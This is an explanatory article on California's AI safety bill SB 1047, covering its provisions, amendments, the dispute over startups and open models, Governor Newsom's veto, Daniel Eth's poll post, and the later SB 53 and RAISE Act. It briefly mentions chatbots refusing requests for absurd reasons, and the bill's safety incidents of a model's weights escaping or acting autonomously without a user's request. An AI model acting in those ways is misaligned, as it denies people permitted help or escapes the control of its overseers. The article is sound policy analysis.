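# Daniel Eth on California's SB 1047 and its veto

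## The bill and Daniel Eth's part in the debate

Daniel Eth is an AI governance researcher who commented on X about California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), a 2024 bill that would have put safety duties on the developers of the most expensive AI models. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. On Bluesky, Eth (2025) gives his field as AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and lists a past affiliation with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. His author page at the research organisation Forethought, *Daniel Eth*, lists one report, published in March 2025 and written with Tom Davidson. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues that AI systems able to do all the work of AI development could set off a feedback loop in which each generation builds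 a better one, even without more computer chips. Neither page shows a tie to the groups that sponsored SB 1047.

Only one of Eth's posts on the bill survives, quoted near the end of *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, a long commentary that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finished no earlier than 30 September 2024, the day after the veto. In the post, which is quoted without a date, Eth wrote "I'll just leave this here", pointed to a poll that the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) had run a few days earlier, and promised a follow-up question on how people would vote. Mowshowitz placed the post next to a plea not to resort to a ballot proposition, a measure that Californians vote on directly.

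Eth's words contain no argument about the bill's thresholds, its liability rules or its effect on startups, so they don't show where he stood on any of these. Mowshowitz quoted a second post by Eth in *AI #78*, an August 2024 issue largely about SB 1047, but that post is about chatbots that refuse requests for absurd reasons. Other people, including Mowshowitz and the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, made the detailed public case for the bill.

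### What the final bill required

The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that both houses passed applied only to "covered models", defined as those whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. The developer had to make a reasonable estimate of that cost, using average market prices for cloud computing when training began.

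A model could also be covered through fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model and taken on a developer's duties for it. A startup that spent $2 million adapting another company's model would not have had those duties.

California's Government Operations Agency would have had to update the two compute thresholds by the start of 2027 and every year after that. It could not have changed the dollar amounts, which would have been adjusted only for inflation. So as computing got cheaper, the law could have stopped covering a model of a given size, and no regulation could have restored that coverage.

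Many of the duties extended to derivative models, meaning copies and modified versions of a covered model. The definition included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. Oddly, its literal wording included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million and used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations. That left out ordinary, cheap fine-tunes, though a court might have read the clause more broadly. The original developer's tests still had to allow for later modifications, which the bill defined to include fine-tuning of any size.

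The danger at issue was a "critical harm". The bill listed four kinds:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- losses on the same scale from a model acting with limited human oversight, where a person who did the same would have committed a serious crime;
- other harms to public safety of comparable severity.

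The definition excluded harms where the model had merely supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. It also excluded harms from other software to which the model had not materially contributed.

Before training a model, the developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers, and be able to shut it down promptly. The developer also had to adopt a written safety and security protocol, and it chose most of what went into it. The protocol had to describe protections adequate to the developer's duty of care, a procedure for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the conditions that would trigger a shutdown. It had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to follow the protocol, put senior staff in charge of it and review it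 every year. It also had to publish a copy, redacting only what public safety, trade secrets or confidentiality law required, and the attorney general could ask for the full version.

Before releasing a model, the developer had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or put it to commercial use. The developer initially made that judgment itself, since the bill required no licence or state approval before release.

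"Reasonable care" is the ordinary standard of negligence law. Courts applying it judge how carefully someone acted given the risks, and they do not require a guarantee that nothing will go wrong. The bill gave courts four factors to weigh, none of them conclusive: the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with the protocols of companies building comparably powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks. The comparison with other companies would have mattered a good deal in practice, because the standard could have risen if one company was careful or fallen if the whole industry was lax.

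The shutdown duty, commonly nicknamed the "kill switch", covered only the model's training and the operation of copies that the developer controlled. The developer did not have to be able to stop copies that other people had downloaded and were running on their own machines.

The bill required each developer, from 1 January 2026, to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the audit report. Developers also had to give the attorney general an annual statement of compliance signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior, with the first due within 30 days of a model's first commercial or public use. They had to report a safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it or having good reason to believe it had happened. Safety incidents included theft or escape of a model's parameters, a critical failure of its controls, and autonomous behaviour that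 no user had requested, provided that the event demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

The whistleblower rules reached further than the rest of the bill. A developer could not prevent or punish employees' reports to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner if the employees had reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the safety rules. They were also protected if they had reasonable cause to believe that any AI model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the model was too small for the bill to cover or the company had broken no law. Contractors and unpaid advisers working on these risks had the same protection. Developers also had to run an anonymous internal channel for complaints and send monthly updates to anyone who complained.

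Under the bill, the attorney general would enforce the safety duties through civil suits. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, that means up to about $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for later ones. The attorney general could also seek court orders and damages, including punitive damages. Court orders did not require any particular harm, so in principle the attorney general could sue before anything had gone wrong.

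The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model, and to be able to cut them off. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with one seat for the open-source community and one for the AI industry, would have approved the Government Operations Agency's regulations before they took effect. The bill outlined plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research, which depended on funding in a later budget.

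### From introduction to the final votes

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, after floating the idea in an outline bill the previous September. It attracted little attention at first. The Senate Judiciary Committee heard the bill on 2 April. That version set up a new state entity to oversee the development of powerful models, according to the committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). Later in the spring, there was a sudden burst of strong objections on Twitter and Substack, according to Mowshowitz's *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?* The Senate nonetheless passed the bill 32 to 1 on 21 May.

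Wiener kept amending the bill. The California Legislature's June text lists six rounds of changes between 20 March and 5 June, and the most important round followed on 15 August. The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16. Because the text had changed, the Senate had to vote again, and it approved the changes the next day by 30 to 9.

The August amendments matter because much of the criticism circulating at the time of the veto was first aimed at earlier drafts. Four of the changes come up repeatedly in the dispute.

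The first change was to the duty of care. Earlier versions required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause critical harm, while the final bill required reasonable care, a standard with a long history in the courts. This shifted the focus from how confident a developer could be about the outcome to how the developer behaved. Supporters who wanted a tough bill regretted the change. Mowshowitz quoted the AI ethicist Carissa Véliz, who listed it among the ways the legislature had weakened the text.

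In July, Fortune (2024) described a version of the bill that required developers to certify their compliance "under penalty of perjury", which is a crime. The final text kept a signed statement but removed the perjury clause, which also removed developers' criminal exposure.

The certificates in the July version would have gone to a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, inside the Government Operations Agency. The August amendments removed the division from the bill. The attorney general would instead receive the compliance statements, and the agency would still make rules, subject to the Board of Frontier Models. The final bill therefore still had an oversight body, although the board was much smaller than a standing division of the state government.

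The last of the four was the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning. Before August, the bill used only computing power to distinguish adapting a model from making a new one. The dollar figure gave small companies a test they could apply by checking their own budgets.

Many of the changes answered requests from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, which had offered to support the bill if the legislature amended it. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic got three of its six major requests in full and mostly got two more, but failed to get customer checks at computing clusters removed. It also asked for 15 days to report incidents instead of 72 hours, which it did not get. One of the requests it mostly got was to narrow the state's power to act before any harm occurs. Véliz took this to mean that the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent practices before a catastrophe.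 The final text still allowed penalties for an imminent threat to public safety and left court orders available, so it did not go quite that far.

The bill divided both the AI industry and the Democratic Party. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California and the youth group Encode Justice. Elon Musk supported it, as did the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote *In Support of SB 1047*. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) named as opponents Meta, OpenAI and several Democratic members of Congress, of whom Nancy Pelosi was the best known. The investment firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator also opposed the bill, as did the researchers Fei-Fei Li, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun. The Berkeley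 professor Ion Stoica headed the 228 signatories of an *Open Letter* asking Newsom to veto it. Anthropic's position was somewhere in between, and after the veto its co-founder Jack Clark called the final version imperfect but "a promising first step".

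## Would the bill have hurt startups and open models?

Much of the organised opposition to SB 1047 spoke for startup founders, academics, and programmers who build on models that larger companies give away. The bill placed no direct duties on these people, but critics argued that it would still hurt them. Eth takes no side on this in his surviving posts, so the defence of the bill here comes mainly from Wiener and Mowshowitz.

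### The critics' case

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, argued at greatest length that the bill would hurt startups and open models. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, an interview the firm posted on 19 June, Anjney Midha (2024), a partner at the firm, compared the operations used to train a model to the steel used to make a car. A truck takes more steel than a sedan, he argued, but the amount of steel is a poor guide to what either can do. He expected algorithms to improve and computing to get cheaper until models trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations matched those trained with that many. He said that a rule built around the largest models of 2024 would then cover small developers.

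Midha thought the $100 million test was no better, because nobody had settled what counts as a training cost. The total might include researchers' salaries, data, earlier training runs or, for a fine-tuned model, the cost of the base model. Unlike startups, big companies could afford lawyers to argue about this. He predicted that most startups would leave for friendlier states or countries.

On 2 August a16z (2024) made the case in more legal terms in a letter to Wiener. It argued that the bill burdened trade between states, which the US Constitution limits, and that existing law already made it a crime to build weapons of mass destruction or launch large cyberattacks. It added that American software companies had always been free to research and publish, with regulation applying only once a product reached consumers. It also pointed out that there were no standard measures of AI safety,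 so auditors and the companies they audited would have little to check against.

Both a16z documents predate the 15 August amendments, though the drafts they address already had the $100 million test. The startup accelerator Y Combinator made similar complaints in a letter, which Wiener quoted and answered on 1 July.

Andrew Ng objected to the bill's basic design. In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, which discussed a draft with the $100 million test, he argued that lawmakers should regulate applications of AI, not the technology itself. Daniel Jeffries, who runs the startup Kentaurus AI, gave Fortune some examples: rules for autonomous weapons, self-driving cars, and scams that use a cloned voice. Midha wanted "zero liability at the model layer". He compared blaming a developer for what someone did with a modified model to blaming a carmaker for a crash in a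 car that the driver had altered.

Fei-Fei Li warned that the bill would stifle innovation and harm the American AI ecosystem. Nancy Pelosi repeated the warning in her statement against the bill. *AI #78* reprints the statement, which also predates the August changes. Mowshowitz complained that Pelosi named no specific flaw, and noted that a16z was Li's main funder. The funding is a reason to check Li's claims, but it doesn't refute them.

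The *Open Letter* headed by Ion Stoica shows that opposition continued after the August amendments. Two other Berkeley computer scientists signed after Stoica, followed by many founders, including Jeffrey Quesnelle of Nous Research. Another signatory, Danielle Fong, had read the amendments and accepted that the bill would not kill AI, but she still disliked it and said it gave her "tsa vibes", a reference to the agency that screens American air passengers.

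### Which companies would have had duties

Suppose a laboratory spends $200 million on computing power and uses 3 × 10^26 operations to train a model. The model exceeds both of the final bill's thresholds, so the laboratory owes the full set of duties. A startup then spends $2 million fine-tuning the model, which buys about 3 × 10^24 operations at the laboratory's prices. The startup would take on a developer's duties only if it used ten times as many operations, 3 × 10^25, and spent more than $10 million. At the same prices, that many operations would cost about $20 million.

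Even the July draft, which lacked the dollar test for fine-tuning, would have spared this startup through its operations test.

In its August letter, a16z claimed that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would fall under the law, because the definition of a derivative model had no threshold. But Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, read the final bill as leaving the original developer responsible for any fine-tune that cost less than $10 million.

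The bill covered a model trained from scratch only if its training used more than 10^26 operations. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, said that no publicly released model had passed that threshold. To show that the bill would cover more models over time, a16z counted those that had used more than 3 × 10^25 operations. It found at least three (Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and probably GPT-4), up from none 16 months earlier. But this count used the wrong threshold, since 3 × 10^25 applied to fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered.

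The firm cited an estimate that the computing power used in training was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, developers using 3 × 10^25 operations to train a model would reach 10^26 in about ten months. So the number of covered models would have risen quickly from zero, first at the largest companies, which Wiener wanted the bill to cover.

Midha's point about efficiency fits an earlier draft of the bill better than the one he was discussing. Mowshowitz's *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* explains that the earlier draft also covered models that performed as well as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. With that rule, better algorithms would have brought cheaper and cheaper models under the bill. Wiener had rewritten the definition of a covered model by 6 June, when Mowshowitz lamented the change in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* (2024).

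Because the bill covered only models costing over $100 million, cheaper computing would instead have taken models out of its reach. Even a steep rise in the number of models above 10^26 operations would not have confirmed the warning about startups unless more companies had also spent over $100 million on a single model.

According to a16z, early-stage startups already routinely reached the bill's $100 million threshold. It pointed out that many had raised more than that from investors, but that money also pays for salaries, offices, data and many separate training runs. The final bill counted only the cost of computing power, which answered Midha's question about salaries and data. Still, the bill had no exemption for young companies, so a startup that spent enough on computing power would have been covered. Wiener went too far when he told founders flatly that startups "aren't covered".

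The bill was more likely to hurt small companies indirectly. If the attorney general persuaded a court to shut down a covered model, every business built on it could lose access overnight, as a16z pointed out. The bill's spending threshold would not have protected those businesses.

No court ever decided whether companies could have avoided the bill by leaving California. Y Combinator thought the bill would apply only to Californian developers, giving companies a "massive incentive" to leave. Wiener replied that it applied to anyone doing business in the state, wherever they were based, as California's privacy law does. The a16z lawyers found no such condition in the text and added that courts presume a state's laws apply only within its borders. Moving would have been enough if the lawyers were right, but under Wiener's reading a company would also have had to give up its Californian customers,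 a far bigger sacrifice.

As proof that the threat was real, a16z pointed to Apple and Meta, which had just held back AI products from the European Union because of its rules. But neither company moved its headquarters. The precedent suggests that Californians might have got some models late or not at all, which would have been a real harm, but a different one from companies leaving the state.

### Prison, proof and lawsuits

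Y Combinator's most alarming claim was that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The draft it criticized did require a certificate signed under penalty of perjury. Wiener answered that perjury requires knowingly making a false statement, so an honest but wrong prediction could not be a crime.

The a16z lawyers had a subtler reply. Under California law, it matters whether a false statement was "willful", and the certificate called for judgments about how bad a harm might be and how likely the safeguards were to fail. They argued that an executive who left out a remote danger might later struggle to show that the omission was innocent. Lawyers would therefore tell companies to list every conceivable risk, which would make the certificates useless to readers. This is plausible, but it is a much weaker claim than Y Combinator's, because the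 executive would still have to know the relevant facts. The August amendments ended the argument by removing the perjury clause.

Midha also said that developers would have to prove that their models "can't possibly be used" for the dangerous purposes listed in the bill. This was wrong when he said it. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out in *Lies and deception* that the draft required only reasonable assurance, which it said did "not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Six weeks after the interview, a16z quoted the same clause in its letter to Wiener and made the better complaint that the bill explained only what reasonable assurance was not.

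The later switch to reasonable care left judges without an established practice to compare developers with, so the firm's point about missing safety benchmarks still has some merit. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), published two days before the veto, said opponents had misstated provisions including the standard of safety and the meaning of perjury.

Wiener's letter also contained a mistake. He argued that the bill added little legal risk, since anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer, and that the attorney general could sue only after a catastrophe. But the a16z letter cited powers in the same draft to seek court orders, even orders to delete a model. Anthropic was also asking for limits on the state's power to enforce the bill before any harm occurred, which would have made little sense if Wiener's description were right.

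Wiener had the stronger argument on existing law, though. The firm argued that contracts between developers and users usually block negligence claims for purely financial losses. That argument hardly applies to the mass casualties at the centre of the bill, since most victims would have signed no such contract. The new civil penalties were also small compared with the cost of such an event. Even a repeat violation involving the $200 million model in the example would have carried a penalty of at most $60 million.

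### Open-weight models

The fear that the bill would ban open-weight models began with its requirement that developers be able to shut down their models. A developer cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded, so a duty to do so would have made release impossible. Wiener said he never intended the requirement to cover those copies and had amended the bill to make that "crystal clear". Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* had already interpreted the early text as applying only to copies in the company's possession.

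In its August letter, a16z still disputed this. It read the draft as limiting the duty to copies under the developer's control for derivative models, but not for the covered model itself. The final bill applied the limit to both. On this point, it required less of open-weight developers than of companies that keep their models on their own servers, because most copies of an open-weight model would be on other people's machines.

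A better objection concerns the developer's duty to allow for later modifications. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for abuse, close accounts and fix weak safeguards. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can train the safeguards away, and nobody can recall the copies. Before publishing, the developer would therefore have had to judge whether the model was safe enough without its safeguards. A model with no dangerous abilities would have been, but if a model could substantially help someone build a biological weapon, reasonable care might well have meant keeping the weights private.

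Mowshowitz accepted this in *AI #78* and credited the policy writer Dean Ball with noticing it. The bill didn't single out developers for publishing weights, but publishing them could be negligent. Representative Zoe Lofgren, who opposed even the amended version, objected that it would hurt open-source development by making developers liable for what others did later. Mowshowitz replied that negligence law already required reasonable care, and asked whether developers had been planning not to take it.

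That reply is not quite sufficient, because ordinary negligence law mostly applies after someone has been hurt, while SB 1047 would have forbidden releasing a model if an unreasonable risk remained. A cautious company might have kept its weights private because it could not tell which risks a court would consider unreasonable. Academics and startups would then have lost access to a free model even though the bill did not cover them. This is the strongest version of the concern about research, and the exemption for small developers does not address it.

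The bill probably wouldn't have hurt startups or open models at first. Llama 3.1 405B, the one open-weight model on a16z's list, was below the bill's compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Any harm would have come with later, larger models, and only if they were dangerous or their developers were unsure whether they were. Ng saw a greater threat, writing after the veto in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* that open source had come closer to a major blow than many people realised.

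Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, became less critical of the bill after it was amended. He had mainly worried that a fixed operations threshold would gradually come to cover everything, and that the shutdown requirement might amount to a ban on open source. In August he said that recent versions had resolved both concerns and that the new $10 million threshold for fine-tuning helped further, though he did not endorse the bill. Samuel Hammond, another earlier critic, called the amended version "a very reasonable bill".

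Ball still opposed the bill after it was amended. In Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, he wrote that he had hoped for a workable compromise and had found Anthropic's proposals sensible, but that many important flaws remained. One was that the Frontier Model Division "still exists in all but name". The newsletter From the New World made the same charge, which has some merit because the final bill left some rule-making to the state.

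Mowshowitz concluded that Ball would have opposed almost any Californian bill of this kind, partly because of his political philosophy and partly because he saw little imminent danger. If so, better drafting would not have settled their disagreement, because someone who doubts that catastrophic misuse is likely will see little reason to give up even one open release.

### What share prices can tell

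Mowshowitz also proposed a test of whether the bill threatened the AI industry as a whole. If it did, shares in AI companies should have risen as the bill's chances of passing into law fell. On 17 September, those odds dropped from 46 to 20 percent on the betting site Polymarket after Newsom spoke of the bill's "chilling effect". Mowshowitz saw no substantial movement in share prices that day or on 30 September, the first day of trading after the veto.

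He put most weight on Nvidia because nearly all the large developers use its chips, so a serious slowdown in AI would have hurt it. Google or Microsoft might conceivably have gained from a law that also burdened their rivals, and Meta's shareholders might have been happy to see the company give away fewer models.

The test can detect only a large effect. A fall of 26 points in the bill's odds should move a share price by about a quarter of the bill's full effect. If SB 1047 would have cost Nvidia 2 percent of its value, its shares should have gained about half a percent on 17 September, which is easy to miss in an ordinary day's trading. Ball thought the betting markets were poor guides and that the veto had been obvious since Newsom's remarks. If he was right, investors learned little on 30 September. Mowshowitz noted that possible damage to quartz supplies at Spruce Pine, which chipmakers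 depend on, made that day's prices harder to interpret.

The flat share prices count against the claim that the bill would have crippled American AI, but we can learn almost nothing from them about young startups, university groups and volunteer projects, which have no publicly traded shares.

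## Newsom's veto and Eth's response

Newsom objected to SB 1047 mainly because it singled out AI models by their size rather than by the danger they posed. In his veto message, printed in the California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2024), he nonetheless agreed with the bill's supporters that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, that AI companies needed safety protocols, and that the state might have to regulate alone if Congress did nothing.

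Newsom argued that a threshold based on cost and computing power would miss smaller, specialised models that might prove "equally or even more dangerous", and so could give the public "a false sense of security". He also thought the bill would burden harmless uses, because it would apply strict standards to large models even for "the most basic functions", without considering whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. The reporters Ben Fritz and Preetika Rana, whom Mowshowitz quoted, gave the examples of small models that sometimes deal with electrical grids and medical records, and large models that answer customer-service questions.

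Newsom also wanted rules based on better evidence about where AI was heading. He announced that Fei-Fei Li, one of the bill's best-known critics, would help develop them, along with the legal scholar Tino Cuéllar and the Berkeley dean Jennifer Chayes.

Newsom's complaint about small models has some merit. Under SB 1047, a company that spent $5 million training a model on biological data would have had no safety duties, however dangerous the model was. His call for adaptable rules only partly counts against the bill, because the bill fixed its dollar amounts but not its compute thresholds.

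Newsom's point about basic functions is weaker. Mowshowitz answered that the bill restricted no functions, since it dealt only with whether a model was safe to release. A general-purpose model that handles customer complaints for one company can help someone else plan a cyberattack, and a rule about permitted uses will not deter a person who intends to commit a crime. Regulating uses makes more sense for the harms Newsom's examples suggest, such as a hospital or lender relying on a bad system, because those organisations can be expected to obey the law.

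### Did Newsom mean it?

The journalist Kelsey Piper asked whether anyone in California believed that Newsom had vetoed the bill for not being comprehensive enough. She accepted that there were reasonable arguments against SB 1047 but said this wasn't one of them, because exempting cheaper models kept barriers low for startups. She blamed lobbyists for the veto. Michael Cohen, another commentator, pointed out that Newsom could have told Wiener's office at any time that the bill didn't go far enough, and that he could also have started with large models and extended the rules later.

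Mowshowitz found the explanation hard to reconcile with Newsom's worry, less than two weeks earlier, about the bill's "chilling effect". Lowering the threshold would have subjected more companies to the bill and made that effect worse. Mowshowitz suggested three likelier motives: a sincere fear of harming the industry, successful lobbying, and Newsom's presidential ambitions. Pelosi added to the confusion by thanking Newsom for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia", although he had just complained that the bill didn't cover small models.

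Neither Piper nor Mowshowitz had direct evidence of Newsom's motives. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed the bill, but that doesn't show that they changed his mind. His two statements can also be reconciled if he thought the bill burdened harmless uses of large models and didn't cover dangerous small ones. But this reading doesn't explain why he preferred no rule to a partial one, when the bill's central requirement was the kind of safety protocol that he said companies must adopt.

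Dean Ball took at least part of Newsom's veto message at face value. In *What Comes After SB 1047?*, published the day after the veto, he pointed to the 17 other AI bills Newsom had signed that session and to Newsom's promise of further regulation. Ball's own reason for supporting the veto was that the bill tried to do too much at once. Its customer checks at data centres, for example, had barely come up in public debate. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, likewise noted that Newsom had affirmed the bill's safety objectives and committed to working with the legislature.

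In *Newsom Touts Regulating Tech While Vetoing Bills Actually Regulating It*, the campaign group Consumer Watchdog accused Newsom of advertising the 17 bills while quietly vetoing more meaningful ones. Ball suspected that Newsom had timed the SB 1047 veto for a San Francisco 49ers game, when few people would be paying attention.

Newsom's record makes it fairly easy to believe that he wanted more AI regulation. The separate claim that he would have signed a broader SB 1047 is much harder to believe, and even Ball did not make it.

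### Eth's poll and the ballot

Eth responded by posting an AIPI poll. Mowshowitz did not reproduce its question or its result. It is probably not the poll that AIPI designed with Ball, because the interviews for that one ended on 14 September, 15 days before the veto. Eth did not explicitly call for a ballot measure. Mowshowitz took Eth's promised follow-up on "how people would vote" to be about one, but it could have been about Newsom's electoral prospects.

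The usual way around a veto is a legislative override, which takes two-thirds of each house, or 27 votes in the Senate and 54 in the Assembly. SB 1047 had passed both houses, with enough votes for an override in the Senate but six too few in the Assembly. California's legislature had also not overridden a governor in more than forty years.

A ballot initiative bypasses the legislature, and the governor cannot veto it. Its sponsors write a law, obtain an official title and summary from the attorney general, and collect signatures from registered voters. If enough people sign, the measure goes to a statewide vote, and a simple majority makes it law.

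A ballot initiative has poor odds. For the November 2026 ballot, sponsors needed 546,651 signatures, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Since 1911 Californians had submitted 2,152 initiatives, of which 19 percent reached the ballot, and voters passed 35 percent of those. About one in fifteen therefore passed, although many of the failures presumably had little money or organisation behind them. The first regular election open to a new initiative was in November 2026, so even a successful campaign would have taken more than two years.

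Mowshowitz gave no detailed argument against the idea, writing only that "nothing is so bad that you have to resort to a ballot proposition." The Hoover Institution's *Why does California have ballot initiatives, and how do they work?* gives the usual case against initiatives, which is that they let wealthy interests and small groups of voters write detailed laws that no committee revises, and that any mistakes are then hard to correct. Unless an initiative provides otherwise, the legislature can't amend it without going back to the voters.

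This would have been a serious drawback for a law like SB 1047. The bill was rewritten repeatedly in 2024, and several of the changes fixed real problems. A careful sponsor could have written the measure so that the legislature or an agency could amend it later, but opponents would still have had two years to raise money against it. They could also have sponsored a rival measure. If two conflicting measures pass, the one with more votes prevails.

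A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's article asked whether an unusual legal route could really be worse than a veto that might cripple the AI industry, contribute to a catastrophe or both. Mowshowitz is generally suspicious of regulation and had made an exception for SB 1047 because he thought the stakes were so high, but he did not explain why the same stakes could not justify an exception for ballot measures. A better answer would have been that the legislature could try again sooner, as it did.

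### How popular was the bill?

The polls show that most Californians supported the bill when pollsters described it to them. In July, AIPI's *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* reported 59 percent in favour and 20 percent against. In August, AIPI's *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes* reported 65 percent in favour and 25 percent against. Critics complained that the questions were slanted. AIPI exists to promote government oversight of catastrophic AI risks, so it is not a neutral pollster.

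Opponents of the bill also asked a slanted question. The *August 2024 California Statewide Survey* (2024) told people that SB 1047 could make small startups pay tens of millions of dollars for failing to carry out "orders from state bureaucrats", then asked whether they supported the bill. The bill would have covered almost no small startups, so the answers are little evidence of what people thought of the actual bill.

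AIPI designed its September poll with Ball to try to settle the argument. They agreed on a question that listed the bill's main requirements and gave both sides' reasons. Opponents feared that the bill would harm open-source AI and concentrate power in a few companies, while supporters feared cyberattacks and biological weapons. The pollsters varied the order of the arguments. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reported that 62 percent of 1,018 likely voters supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it. Support was 68 percent among Democrats, 58 percent among independents and 53 percent among Republicans. The 37-point lead was almost the same as July's 39, so the earlier wording had probably not distorted the result much.

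Support was weaker on the poll's other questions. When people heard a fuller set of arguments, including the case for leaving long-term risks to the federal government, 54 percent sided with supporters and 28 percent with opponents. When they heard who was on each side, the split was 48 to 33, with 19 percent unsure. The lead fell from 37 points to 26 and then to 15. Because the questions were different, the drop doesn't cleanly measure people changing their minds, but it suggests that a ballot measure would have had a harder time than the headline figure implies, since a campaign would have given voters a lot of this information.

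Some evidence of public support came from sources other than the bill's backers. The University of Southern California polled Californians and reported that voters supported the bill. Fortune (2024) reported that a national YouGov poll put support at nearly 80 percent. According to an article in The Guardian, six statewide polls gave arguments for and against the bill and still found strong majorities for it. The article acknowledged that sympathetic groups had commissioned or run the surveys it cited.

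The more serious objection is that few voters had thought about the issue. In poll results from July, AIPI (2024) found that 47 percent wanted their state legislators to vote for the bill and 15 percent wanted them to vote against it, but 38 percent were not sure. Mowshowitz accepted the objection, and AIPI concedes in describing its own work that AI matters less to voters than other political topics. A governor can ignore a large majority if almost nobody in it will change their vote over the issue. And as Ball argued, popular support doesn't make a bill good. If Eth's point was that Newsom had gone against public opinion, these polls support him, but they aren't evidence against the critics' objections to the bill itself.

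### The laws that followed

Mowshowitz and Samuel Hammond warned that the bill's opponents would regret the veto. Hammond thought Newsom now wanted a bill covering AI models of all sizes, and predicted that California's next attempt would be a "SAG-AFTRA bill from hell", meaning one shaped by the actors' union. Mowshowitz expected something like the European Union's AI Act, with an ever-growing list of things that anyone deploying an AI system must do or prevent. He thought small companies and academics would be hit hardest.

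Ball opposed SB 1047 but shared this fear. In *What Comes After SB 1047?* he argued that politicians who set out to regulate "high stakes" uses tend to end up regulating almost everything. He noted that official lists of critical infrastructure include casinos and ballparks. California already required prospective state contractors to document all their uses of generative AI. He suggested splitting up SB 1047 and considering audits, whistleblower protection and transparency separately.

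The outcome was much closer to Ball's suggestion than to Hammond's prediction. Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, which drew on recommendations from the experts Newsom had appointed. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* called it "watered-down". Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models that took over 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | Developers of models over 10^26 operations, with most duties only for companies with annual revenue above $500 million |
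| Safety plan | Write, publish and follow one | Write, publish and follow one |
| Release | Forbidden if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | Allowed, but the developer must publish a report on the model |
| Shutdown ability | Required | Not required |
| Independent audit | Every year | Not required |
| Reporting of incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
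| Penalties | Up to 10 percent of the cost of training computation, then 30 percent | Up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53 also kept the plan for CalCompute and protection for whistleblowers, though for a narrower group of employees. It dropped the customer checks at computing clusters. The 15-day deadline was the one Anthropic had wanted in 2024. For a model that cost $200 million to train, the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $20 million to $1 million.

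Newsom's signing of SB 53 is the best evidence about his veto message. SB 53 uses the same compute threshold as SB 1047 and adds a revenue test that exempts smaller companies from most of its requirements. It applies regardless of whether a model is used in a hospital or a call centre. If these features had been decisive in 2024, he should have vetoed SB 53 as well. The bills differ more in what they require of companies, which fits the view that he mainly worried about the burden on the industry. He could reply that by 2025 he had the expert advice he had asked for, but that would explain only his new confidence, not why he no longer worried about small models.

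New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. Like SB 1047, the version the legislature passed would have forbidden the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the law close to SB 53, though with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. In 2026 California returned to auditing, which SB 53 had left out, in separate legislation.

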